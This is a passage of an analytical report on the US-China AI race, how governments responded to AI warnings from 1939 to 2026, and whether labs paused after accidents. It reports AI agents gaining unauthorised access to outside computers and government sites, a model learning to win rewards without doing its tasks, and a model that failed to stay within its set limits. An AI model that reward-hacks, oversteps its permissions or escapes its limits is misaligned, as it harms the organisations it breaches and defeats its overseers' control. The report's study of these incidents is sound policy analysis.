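Each government can use figures on where researchers work to judge how quickly its rival is catching up. In most of the race models, a leader becomes less careful when it learns that its lead is shrinking.

Industry and academics have used the figures to raise the alarm in the United States. When asked in late 2025 whether the United States could fall behind China, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said it absolutely could. He also said that a country must win over developers to lead in AI. Nvidia earns more when countries invest heavily in AI, so he is not neutral. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI’s Talent Base*, argue that DeepSeek's home-grown team undermines the assumption that the United States has a natural lead in talent. They warned in a September 2026 report that American advantages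 in science and engineering talent are narrowing rapidly.

Zegart and Johnston recommend better education and more effort to attract and keep researchers, neither of which requires a laboratory to skip a safety test. A larger national pool of researchers could also supply more safety specialists. The argument for speed depends on the further claims that China will use its researchers to overtake the United States and that the United States can prevent this by developing AI faster.

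Officials on both sides have mostly cited the movement of people and knowledge to justify controls. American lawmakers wanted universities to account for links with China. Chinese ministries named illegal technology transfers among the reasons for the new exit rules, whose opening clause refers to protecting sovereignty, security and development interests. Such controls can make racing easier to defend, though they do not speed up research. An official who has told the public that a few engineers are vital to national security will find it harder to argue that the country can safely slow down.

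The two sets of controls can also reinforce each other. If American suspicion persuades a researcher to stay in China instead of coming to the United States, China has one more researcher than if she had moved and the United States has one fewer, so the gap between them changes by two. China then appears further ahead in the next count, which gives American officials a new reason for alarm. When China restricts travel in response to losing a company like Manus, Americans may conclude that it has something valuable to hide.

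Counts of researchers are a poor measure of how close the United States and China are in AI. The United States still has much better access to advanced chips, and its companies produced the strongest models in 2025 even though more NeurIPS authors worked in China. An official who took China's 41% share of those authors, against 34% for the United States, as proof that China had taken the lead could start a programme based on a false belief, as American officials may have done with Soviet missiles in the 1950s.

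### Whether shared training makes restraint easier

The movement of researchers between the two countries may also make an agreement to slow down easier to reach. Sheehan and Zhuang describe the Chinese and American research communities as "deeply intertwined" through people, ideas and models. They do not discuss arms control, but the ties they describe could support an argument for restraint. Researchers who trained together use the same terms for the same failures and can ask each other informally whether a warning is serious. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two rivals can keep to a slower pace only if each knows that the other also believes in the danger, and former classmates might establish this more quickly than diplomats could.

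However, researchers also share technical knowledge through these friendships. If a conversation about a dangerous model reveals how its developers trained it, the lagging side catches up, and the leader may speed up in response. Shared training did not stop Yang Zhilin from building a company that competes with American laboratories. Even researchers who understand one another well rarely decide what their governments do.

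If the argument is right, Chinese laboratories whose leaders trained in the United States should be more willing than others of similar size and resources to publish safety results or accept outside tests. There are too few such laboratories for a firm answer, but there are enough individual researchers to study. Co-authorship records could help test whether researchers with co-authors in the other country are more likely to sign joint statements on AI risk, though any link may arise because people who already favour cooperation seek out foreign co-authors.

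China's travel limits make such contact harder for the people whose agreement would matter most. The founder of a leading laboratory may need government permission to attend a meeting abroad, even one where students can still present papers.

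## How governments have responded to news about AI

Governments affect who does AI research through visas and travel bans. They can also fund development, regulate it, cut off a rival's supplies or negotiate, and their choice depends partly on how they interpret a warning. If a technology could destroy a city, a government has reason both to keep everyone away from it and to acquire it before an enemy does.

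To judge how a piece of news affected a government, it helps to know what the government had already planned, what it did afterwards and what else was happening at the time. Most of the famous cases look weaker after these checks.

### Warnings about earlier weapons

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had largely drafted. Einstein warned that uranium might soon make extremely powerful bombs possible. He added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and that scientists in Berlin were repeating American experiments. Although Einstein and Szilard feared the bomb, they asked Roosevelt to speed up American research rather than to prevent the bomb from being built.

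Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt about the atomic bomb had less effect than its fame suggests. Roosevelt set up a committee with $6,000 for its first year. The programme became large only after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible and the United States entered the war. Germany decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale, so the Americans spent much of the war racing a rival that had largely dropped out. They continued the programme after learning this in late 1944.

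In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He inferred that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Stalin had other sources, as Soviet spies had reported the British findings the year before. He approved a small programme and made it a top priority only after the United States had destroyed Hiroshima. In both the United States and the Soviet Union, a warning led to modest research, and large-scale funding followed firmer evidence that a bomb would work.

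The biological case is a purer example of Bostrom's attention hazard. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote in a 1999 memo that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easily anyone could make them. A reporter found the memo on a computer he bought in Kabul after the Taliban fell. Al-Qaeda then recruited scientists and set up a laboratory, but apparently never obtained a virulent strain of anthrax. Zawahiri mentioned that the weapons were easy to make as well as dangerous, so a warning about the danger alone might have interested him less.

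### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one. In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Two professors who had advised the government told the New York Times that the match had been a kind of Sputnik moment for officials.

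The Chinese government was already promoting AI before AlphaGo's match in March 2016. Its "Internet Plus" policy of July 2015 listed AI among its priorities. Several ministries issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, only two months after the match, so they had probably begun work on it beforehand. That October the Obama administration published its own AI research strategy, which gave Chinese officials another sign that the United States was serious about AI. AlphaGo therefore probably made AI more urgent for Chinese officials and led them to set higher targets.

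The Go match was almost entirely news about what AI could do, and governments could want the technology without fearing it. A state can evidently start a national AI programme without hearing any warning about AI risk. People who blame warnings for the race therefore have to show that the warnings had an effect beyond that of the advances governments could see for themselves.

### The warnings of 2023 and the Bletchley summit

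In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. In May hundreds of researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction.

Britain responded most visibly. In April, before the extinction statement, its government announced £100 million for a taskforce to build national capability in models like the one behind ChatGPT and help the economy adopt them. By September, after the statement, ministers had turned the taskforce into a group that studied the dangers of frontier models, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute, which tests those models. Of these cases, this is the best evidence that news of danger can change how a government uses money it had set aside for competing.

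In November 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to a non-binding declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Sunak held the summit partly because of warnings about AI risk, but also because ChatGPT had made AI an urgent subject for governments and he wanted Britain to have a leading role in it.

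The United States and China went on competing after they signed the Bletchley Declaration at the November 2023 AI safety summit. The United States had restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and tightened the rules two weeks before the summit. Two weeks after the summit, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα θα πραγματοποιήσουν κυβερνητικές συνομιλίες για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2023). Officials first met in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed technical risks and global governance, and China objected to the American restrictions on its AI industry, according to 24 Chasa's *Радио Китай* (2024), which cited Chinese state radio.

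### "Situational Awareness" and a Manhattan Project for AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, combined all three kinds of news in "Situational Awareness", a series of essays he published in June 2024. He expected superintelligence soon, thought people might lose control of it, and argued that China could still catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, quote his claim that in this race "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

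Aschenbrenner used the danger as an argument for speed. He wanted the United States to have a lead large enough to give up part of it for safety at the most dangerous stage (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Armstrong's model supports one step of this argument, since a leader with a wide margin can be careful without being overtaken. But the United States would first have to gain that margin without making China speed up too, and then actually give some of it up.

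Rendall and colleagues doubt that this would work. Aschenbrenner seemed to assume that China would not start a war to stop the United States from building superintelligence first. He also assumed that an American government would want to use its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people intend. A government with a monopoly on superintelligence could also use it against its own citizens, which was part of what Aschenbrenner feared from China.

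In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that Aschenbrenner's essays had reportedly been influential in American policy circles, but that does not show that the essays led to this proposal. The commission's job is to look for threats from China, so it might have recommended such a programme anyway. It also had no power to create one. Eight months later Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still found relatively little government investment in the most advanced AI, which private companies were funding.

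### DeepSeek, the Paris summit and the American Action Plan

Many commentators treated DeepSeek's R1 as the shock that turned American policy towards winning. The dates do not fit this well.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1. Trump takes office and revokes Biden's 2023 order on AI safety |
| 21 January | Trump announces Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres |
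| 23 January | Trump orders his advisers to write a plan for American leadership in AI |
| 27 January | Nvidia loses almost $600 billion in market value. Trump calls DeepSeek a wake-up call |
| 10–11 February | Governments meet in Paris for the AI Action Summit |
| 23 July | The White House publishes the plan |

Trump had ordered the plan four days before he called DeepSeek a wake-up call, and during the 2024 campaign his party had promised to revoke Biden's order. So the election explains the change of direction better than R1 does. DeepSeek may have affected what went into the plan over the following six months, but the only good way to find out would be to compare early drafts with the final text.

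At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China and about 60 others signed. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, although the institute continued to test frontier models. Governments had received the first International AI Safety Report in January, so they had more organised information about the dangers than at Bletchley, yet they gave safety less attention. But France had already decided in 2024 to broaden the agenda to investment, jobs and public uses of AI, so the summit's priorities were not a response to the report or to DeepSeek.

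The American plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls victory "imperative" for the United States and its allies. It also directs agencies to test frontier models for national security risks and to support research on controlling AI. Evidently, a government can take some dangers seriously without slowing down, particularly dangers that an enemy or a terrorist could exploit.

American policy has not consistently followed the logic of a race. The United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chips and let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, whereas a government that only wanted to win would try to slow its rival's companies. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington was not fully committed to racing. Nvidia's commercial interests also influenced policy, and they conflicted with the aim of slowing China.

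### What Washington did after September 2026

By September 2026, American officials had heard several alarming pieces of news within about ten weeks: OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, and Amodei had called for a slower pace. Trump rejected a slowdown. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying in mid-September, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Late that month he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

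Trump reached two agreements about AI's risks in the same fortnight. The first came out of Xi's visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September. The United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share (InfoCom, 2026).

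The September warnings probably did not produce the channel by themselves. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked on it in meetings with Chinese officials before the summit, and Biden's talks in 2023 and 2024 were a precedent. The two leaders also wanted something to announce. AI was one part of an eight-point package that included tariff cuts on $30 billion of trade, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

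In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, experts told VOA they expected the channel to cover accidents more than general policy. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. OpenAI's agents had done this to Hugging Face, and Australia later said one had breached a government health data portal. The channel is therefore a more direct response to the accidents of 2026 than to predictions of extinction.

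Triolo also pointed out that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Reporting an accident also reveals something about what a state's systems can do, so the channel could spread news of capabilities as well as dangers. Governments may hold back the most worrying incidents for this reason. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

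Even the agreement's wording may have an effect. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term, but Beijing said only that it respected the American wording. Officials in both countries now have to prepare for talks explicitly about superintelligence. This may help them take the risk of losing control of AI seriously, or it may convince sceptics in Beijing that Washington expects to build something decisive.

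Trump's second agreement was with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It resembles the July 2023 agreement in which seven companies promised Biden they would let outside experts test their models before release, but it goes further by giving auditors and company boards a continuing role. The White House was considering whether to make the new accord's terms binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

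On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vance and Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The force oversees the safety accord, and Trump said its purpose was to make sure that America kept leading the world in the technology (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026).

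### From the agreements to December

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in command, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Six days later the United States tightened its chip controls again to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The new rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China threatened countermeasures.

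Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump told the summit he opposed "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Trump also said AI was almost entirely positive but had some negative aspects that needed great care.

Bessent gave a more hopeful account of the meeting. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decisions AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (interview quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The commitment he described is much broader than the one Biden and Xi made in November 2024, which was that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the Chinese statement reported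 by Xinhua, the state news agency, referred only to keeping AI under human control, so it is unclear whether Beijing accepted the broader commitment.

Chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in the Chinese account of the meeting. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, told The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*) that the two sides could make progress much more easily on farm trade than on AI or export controls.

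At a meeting on 3 December, American officials set deadlines for the companies that had signed the accord. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will stop models from gaining access to systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for internal controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. These dates come from a White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

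None of these steps requires anyone to develop AI more slowly. The accord calls for companies to watch their models more closely, the channel would help after an accident, and the chip rule slows only China. The warnings and accidents may have affected how much safety work the government expected but did not change its policy on speed. The audits could be useful later if the companies agree on a pace and need to check that their rivals are keeping to it.

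It is also hard to say which news mattered most. The summer's accidents had reached government websites, and polls before the November midterm elections showed that voters wanted more caution. Records of what officials discussed before Coxon's post and Amodei's call would help separate these causes. The companies' wishes matter too, since a voluntary accord may suit them better than a law.

### An experiment on messages about an arms race

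Governments hear many kinds of news at once, but an experiment can vary one message at a time. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, ran one in June 2018 as part of a preregistered survey of 2,000 American adults. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

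| Article | Main message | Person quoted |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalist | The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China | A senior National Security Council official |
| Risks of the race | The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war | Elon Musk |
| Common humanity | The same risk, with a plea to use AI for the good of all people | Stephen Hawking |

Participants then said how much they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

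On average, people weakly agreed with both cooperation and military investment. Their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated (the correlation was −0.05), so people who supported cooperation were not noticeably less likely to support military investment. A president could therefore have public support for both an incident channel and tighter chip controls.

The nationalist and common-humanity articles had no detectable effect. The article with Musk's warning reduced support for military investment but did not clearly increase support for cooperation. The size of the reduction is uncertain. Zhang and Dafoe put it at 27% in their discussion of the results, without explaining there what the percentage measures, but call it slight in their summary.

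This is weak evidence that a warning about racing makes the public less keen to race. Musk's and Hawking's articles both mentioned a catastrophic war, yet only Musk's had an effect. The researchers made six comparisons, one for each combination of three articles and two policies. If no article had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual test of statistical significance would still be about one in four.

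The experiment also cannot show how talk of a race affects people, because its introduction told all participants that a race was beginning, including those who saw no article. This may have made the nationalist article redundant. A new version should tell some participants nothing about a race, and should include officials or their advisers as well as the public. It should also add a warning that AI itself could escape human control, since the 2018 articles were about war between countries.

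The survey also shows how news about rivals can mislead. Each participant rated either American or Chinese AI research against that of other industrialised countries. About 46% of those asked about American research rated it above average or best in the world, compared with 52% of those asked about Chinese research. Zhang and Dafoe considered both countries world leaders, but cited a study that put China's AI capability at about half of America's. They warned that exaggerating China's capability could increase tensions.

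### Whether talk of a race causes one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it can start a race and discourage the cooperation that might prevent one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum develop the argument by describing how each side's fear can come true because both acted on it. A state that races may convince its opponent that racing is the only way to avoid domination, and the opponent may also wrongly conclude that the two could never have agreed to hold back.

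People who favour racing reply that the rival will race anyway. If so, most of the danger would arise whatever the first state did, and joining the race would add only a little risk while greatly reducing that state's chance of being dominated. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no real opponent is certain to race no matter what the other state does. They do not say whether a state should race if it did face such an opponent.

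Their paper scores the possible outcomes for one state, first as supporters of racing see them and then after allowing for the risks of racing and for doubts that the winner could dominate the loser:

| View | Neither races | Only this state races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After the objections | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

On the supporters' scores, racing is better whatever the rival does. The revised scores weaken the case for racing less than they seem to. If the rival holds back, racing and holding back both score 3, but if the rival races, racing scores 1 and holding back scores 0. Even a small chance that the rival will race therefore makes racing the better choice, as long as the state's own decision does not affect the rival's.

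The case for holding back depends on how much it lowers the chance that the rival races. If this state's racing would make the rival certain to race, then on the revised scores racing earns 1, and holding back earns 3 if the rival also holds back. Holding back is therefore better on average when the chance that the rival races anyway is below two-thirds. On the supporters' scores, that chance has to be below one-third. If this state's racing only raises the rival's chance of racing from 50% to 80%, holding back is slightly better on the revised scores (1.5 against 1.4) but clearly worse on the supporters' scores (1.5 against 2.4). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum chose the numbers only to rank the outcomes, so these thresholds are illustrations. They do show that someone can accept every argument about the dangers of racing and still want to race, because he thinks the rival will race whatever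 his own state does.

The evidence on China's intentions is mixed. Its 2017 plan, published years before the American Action Plan, shows that it wanted its industry to lead in AI by 2030. But that goal doesn't imply that China would neglect safety to reach superintelligence first. Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concluded that the story of China racing to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors benefit from the story. OpenAI, for example, told the American government that restrictions on using copyrighted material would hurt the country in its race with China.

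In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum gave three signs that the two countries were not yet in a full race: governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and companies published many advanced models for anyone to download. China's travel controls have since weakened the second sign. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still thought China was not obviously talking or acting as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first, but they feared it would feel compelled to try if the story of a race took hold. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought China was close enough to believe it could catch up, which complicates cooperation. He also thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the two countries could achieve.

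Chinese planning documents would be the best evidence of whether American talk of a race makes China race. If it does, Chinese funding and deadlines should change after American speeches and plans, even when no American company has recently released a much better model. If they change only after new models or new chip controls, officials in Beijing are responding to what Americans do, and more careful language in Washington would achieve little.

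### Threatening a rival's project

A state that believes the warnings could also try to stop its rival. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, in which states deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to disable any project that comes close. The threats would include sabotage, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missiles.

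Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such threats might delay the most advanced systems and leave more time for safety research. They would not stop progress permanently, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers manage without the large data centres that an enemy can target. The threats work only if each government believes that the other considers advanced AI extremely dangerous or decisive. If one thinks the other is bluffing, it may keep developing it and provoke an attack. If companies make their data centres hard to sabotage, governments could carry out the threat only with missiles.

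Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That disbelief may make them less likely to start a war over it, but also less likely to guard against losing control of it. A warning that convinced them could reverse both effects. Such a warning would be safer if it persuaded governments that nobody could control a superintelligence than if it persuaded them that whoever built one first would rule the others.

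## Whether companies slow down after news of danger

None of the agreements that governments reached in late 2026 limited the speed of AI development, so any slowdown had to come from the companies themselves. This section covers Google's reaction to a rival's breakthrough, ChatGPT, and the series of pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026 in response to accidents involving their own systems.

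### Google after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By January, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was trying to get AI products approved faster, according to a company presentation that the New York Times reviewed. Under the "Green Lane" initiative, Google pushed the employees who check whether its technology is fair and ethical to approve products more quickly. It also planned to let development teams do some of their own reviews, and to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept in releases.

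Sam Altman replied publicly that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase". He promised that OpenAI would instead accept less risk as its models became more powerful.

Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT came out. A month later it merged its Brain laboratory with DeepMind. This is a clear case of racing, because a competitor threatened Google's search business and Google planned to respond by working faster and taking more risk. It did so despite warnings, including one from Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind for Google and had just used an interview with Time to urge competitors to be more careful.

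However, the presentation records only what managers intended. It doesn't show how many reviews Google shortened, or whether its reviewers would otherwise have held Bard back.

### The 2023 letter

The day after Bard opened, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed it by the time ITPro published *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*.

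No leading laboratory announced such a pause. In May, Google said it was training Gemini, which it later presented as better than GPT-4 on most tests. In July, Anthropic released Claude 2 and Meta released Llama 2. The same month, Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, although he had signed the letter.

Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. If that was true, OpenAI did roughly what the letter's signatories had asked. But it had released GPT-4 only eight days before the letter and was still building products on it, so it might have waited just as long without the letter.

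Companies' failure to pause in 2023 is also only weak evidence that they ignore danger they believe in. The letter described possible harms rather than an accident at any particular company, and a laboratory that stopped could not know whether the others would. In later interviews, many signatories said they had neither expected nor wanted a pause. Some had hoped the letter would give developers a way out of a race they felt unable to leave.

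### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in a new version of its safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

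Anthropic's stated reason was therefore competition, which fits the logic of Armstrong's model. But the exception applies when several companies are close, which is when the promise would have mattered most. Each company may then need to know that the others would stop before it stops itself, and Anthropic had now told its rivals that it might not stop. A company far ahead can pause without that assurance.

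Yet Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had interrupted its work twice between February and April. Both interruptions concerned reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. In February the company threw away three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview because the model was learning to win rewards without doing the tasks properly. In April it froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month because it was producing tasks faster than it could check them. During the freeze it found problems in over 10% of the tasks and removed those tasks until they were fixed.

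Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy that spring, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Those engineers were at most 3% of the company, based on an estimate of at least 5,000 staff. These measures were limited and voluntary, but they show that a company can withdraw a general promise to pause and still delay part of its work when it finds a specific fault.

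### The sequence from July to December 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that its AI systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during tests. The table lists the steps towards caution that followed alongside the work that continued.

| 2026 | Steps towards caution | Work that continued |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI restricts what its most capable models can do in its research systems. Staff of several laboratories publish "Pacing the Frontier" | OpenAI keeps selling its existing models |
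| August | OpenAI and Anthropic pause parts of their training | OpenAI continues smaller training runs, and restarts its largest on 28 August |
| Early September | OpenAI still holds back some smaller experiments. Amodei calls for a slower pace | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September–1 October | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models and reportedly shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI releases three smaller models and Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
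| November | | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |
| December | American officials set deadlines for the safety measures in the White House accord | The accord sets no limit on speed |

More than 1,300 employees eventually signed the July letter "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories when it came out on 28 July, including Dario Amodei and two other Anthropic founders, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories said the world lacked the technical and governance tools to pace progress across the whole frontier, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. Because they were asking for preparations and not for anyone to slow down yet, as the blogger thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a company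 could endorse the letter and keep working at full speed.

In its first pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and postponed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading laboratory slowing a model because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued throughout.

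That pause had mostly ended by September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, and describes the postponed runs as training for future versions of Astra. Nolan reports that OpenAI gave a slightly different account at a press briefing, saying that on that date it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. In both accounts, OpenAI was working on Astra's successor before it released Astra on 3 September.

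Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks. It also stopped outside organisations from testing its unreleased models' cyberattack skills until the testers agreed to stricter precautions. By 31 August, the tests and most of the training had resumed, although some tasks still awaited a manual review or better monitoring. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) said of the two companies that "neither is stopping".

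On 12 September Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries (ANI, September 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*). Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Altman promised that OpenAI would match this commitment, and Musk posted that Amodei was right. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also lists Hassabis as a supporter. Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, implying that the whole industry did not need to slow down and noting that Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, September 2026, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

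The companies thus agreed most readily to give evaluators access, which does not directly slow anyone down. None of them named a speed or a date, or said what it would give up if the others did the same.

OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after one of its research models gained limited access to the internet without permission. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company used the pause to have teams of AI agents attack its defences, and then repaired the weaknesses they found.

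During the second pause, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). This is the strongest example of restraint in the sequence, because OpenAI gave up a product it could have sold. The delay was fairly short, though. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (*OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol*, 2026), so customers who expected a better Astra in October waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer, depending on the planned release date.

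### Accidents, staff and publicity

OpenAI and Anthropic might have paused because of what they learned from the accidents, pressure from their staff, or bad publicity. All three were present in the summer of 2026, but the timing and scope of the pauses help distinguish their effects.

The accidents explain the pauses best. OpenAI says it began restricting its research systems immediately after the Hugging Face break-in. It learned of its agents' part in the break-in on 20 July, eight days before the employees' letter. It stopped the kinds of work that had gone wrong, such as letting models run code or reach the internet, and restarted each kind once it met new security requirements. A company that only wanted to look responsible would have had less reason to match the pause so closely to what had gone wrong.

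News of one company's accident also made another more careful. Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to investigate, and that it then discovered three incidents of its own. Anthropic took the news as a sign that it might have the same problem, probably because the two companies build and test their systems in similar ways. In many race models, a company instead treats bad news about a rival as an opportunity to get ahead.

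But OpenAI denied that the accident was the whole explanation. It told reporters that its new measures were part of a broader tightening of standards as models became more capable, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In its own post, OpenAI gave two reasons for the slowdown: the break-in and early evidence that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities. The second reason was as much about capability as danger, because the same test results made Astra both more valuable to customers and more dangerous to train. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and then released it with restrictions.

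Nolan reports that the companies paused "partly in response" to their employees' concerns. This is plausible, but the letter cannot have caused the restrictions that OpenAI imposed before it came out. It could still have influenced the later training pause, or made managers more willing to accept the drawbacks. Staff pressure is hard to separate from executives' own views, since some executives also signed the letter.

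Publicity explains the early measures least well. Anthropic froze its training tasks in April but did not describe the freeze publicly until the end of August. Publicity more plausibly influenced OpenAI's second pause, which came within two weeks of Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, September 2026) linked that pause to incidents from the summer that OpenAI had just made public. But the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, so it must have begun around 20 September, several days before the disclosure.

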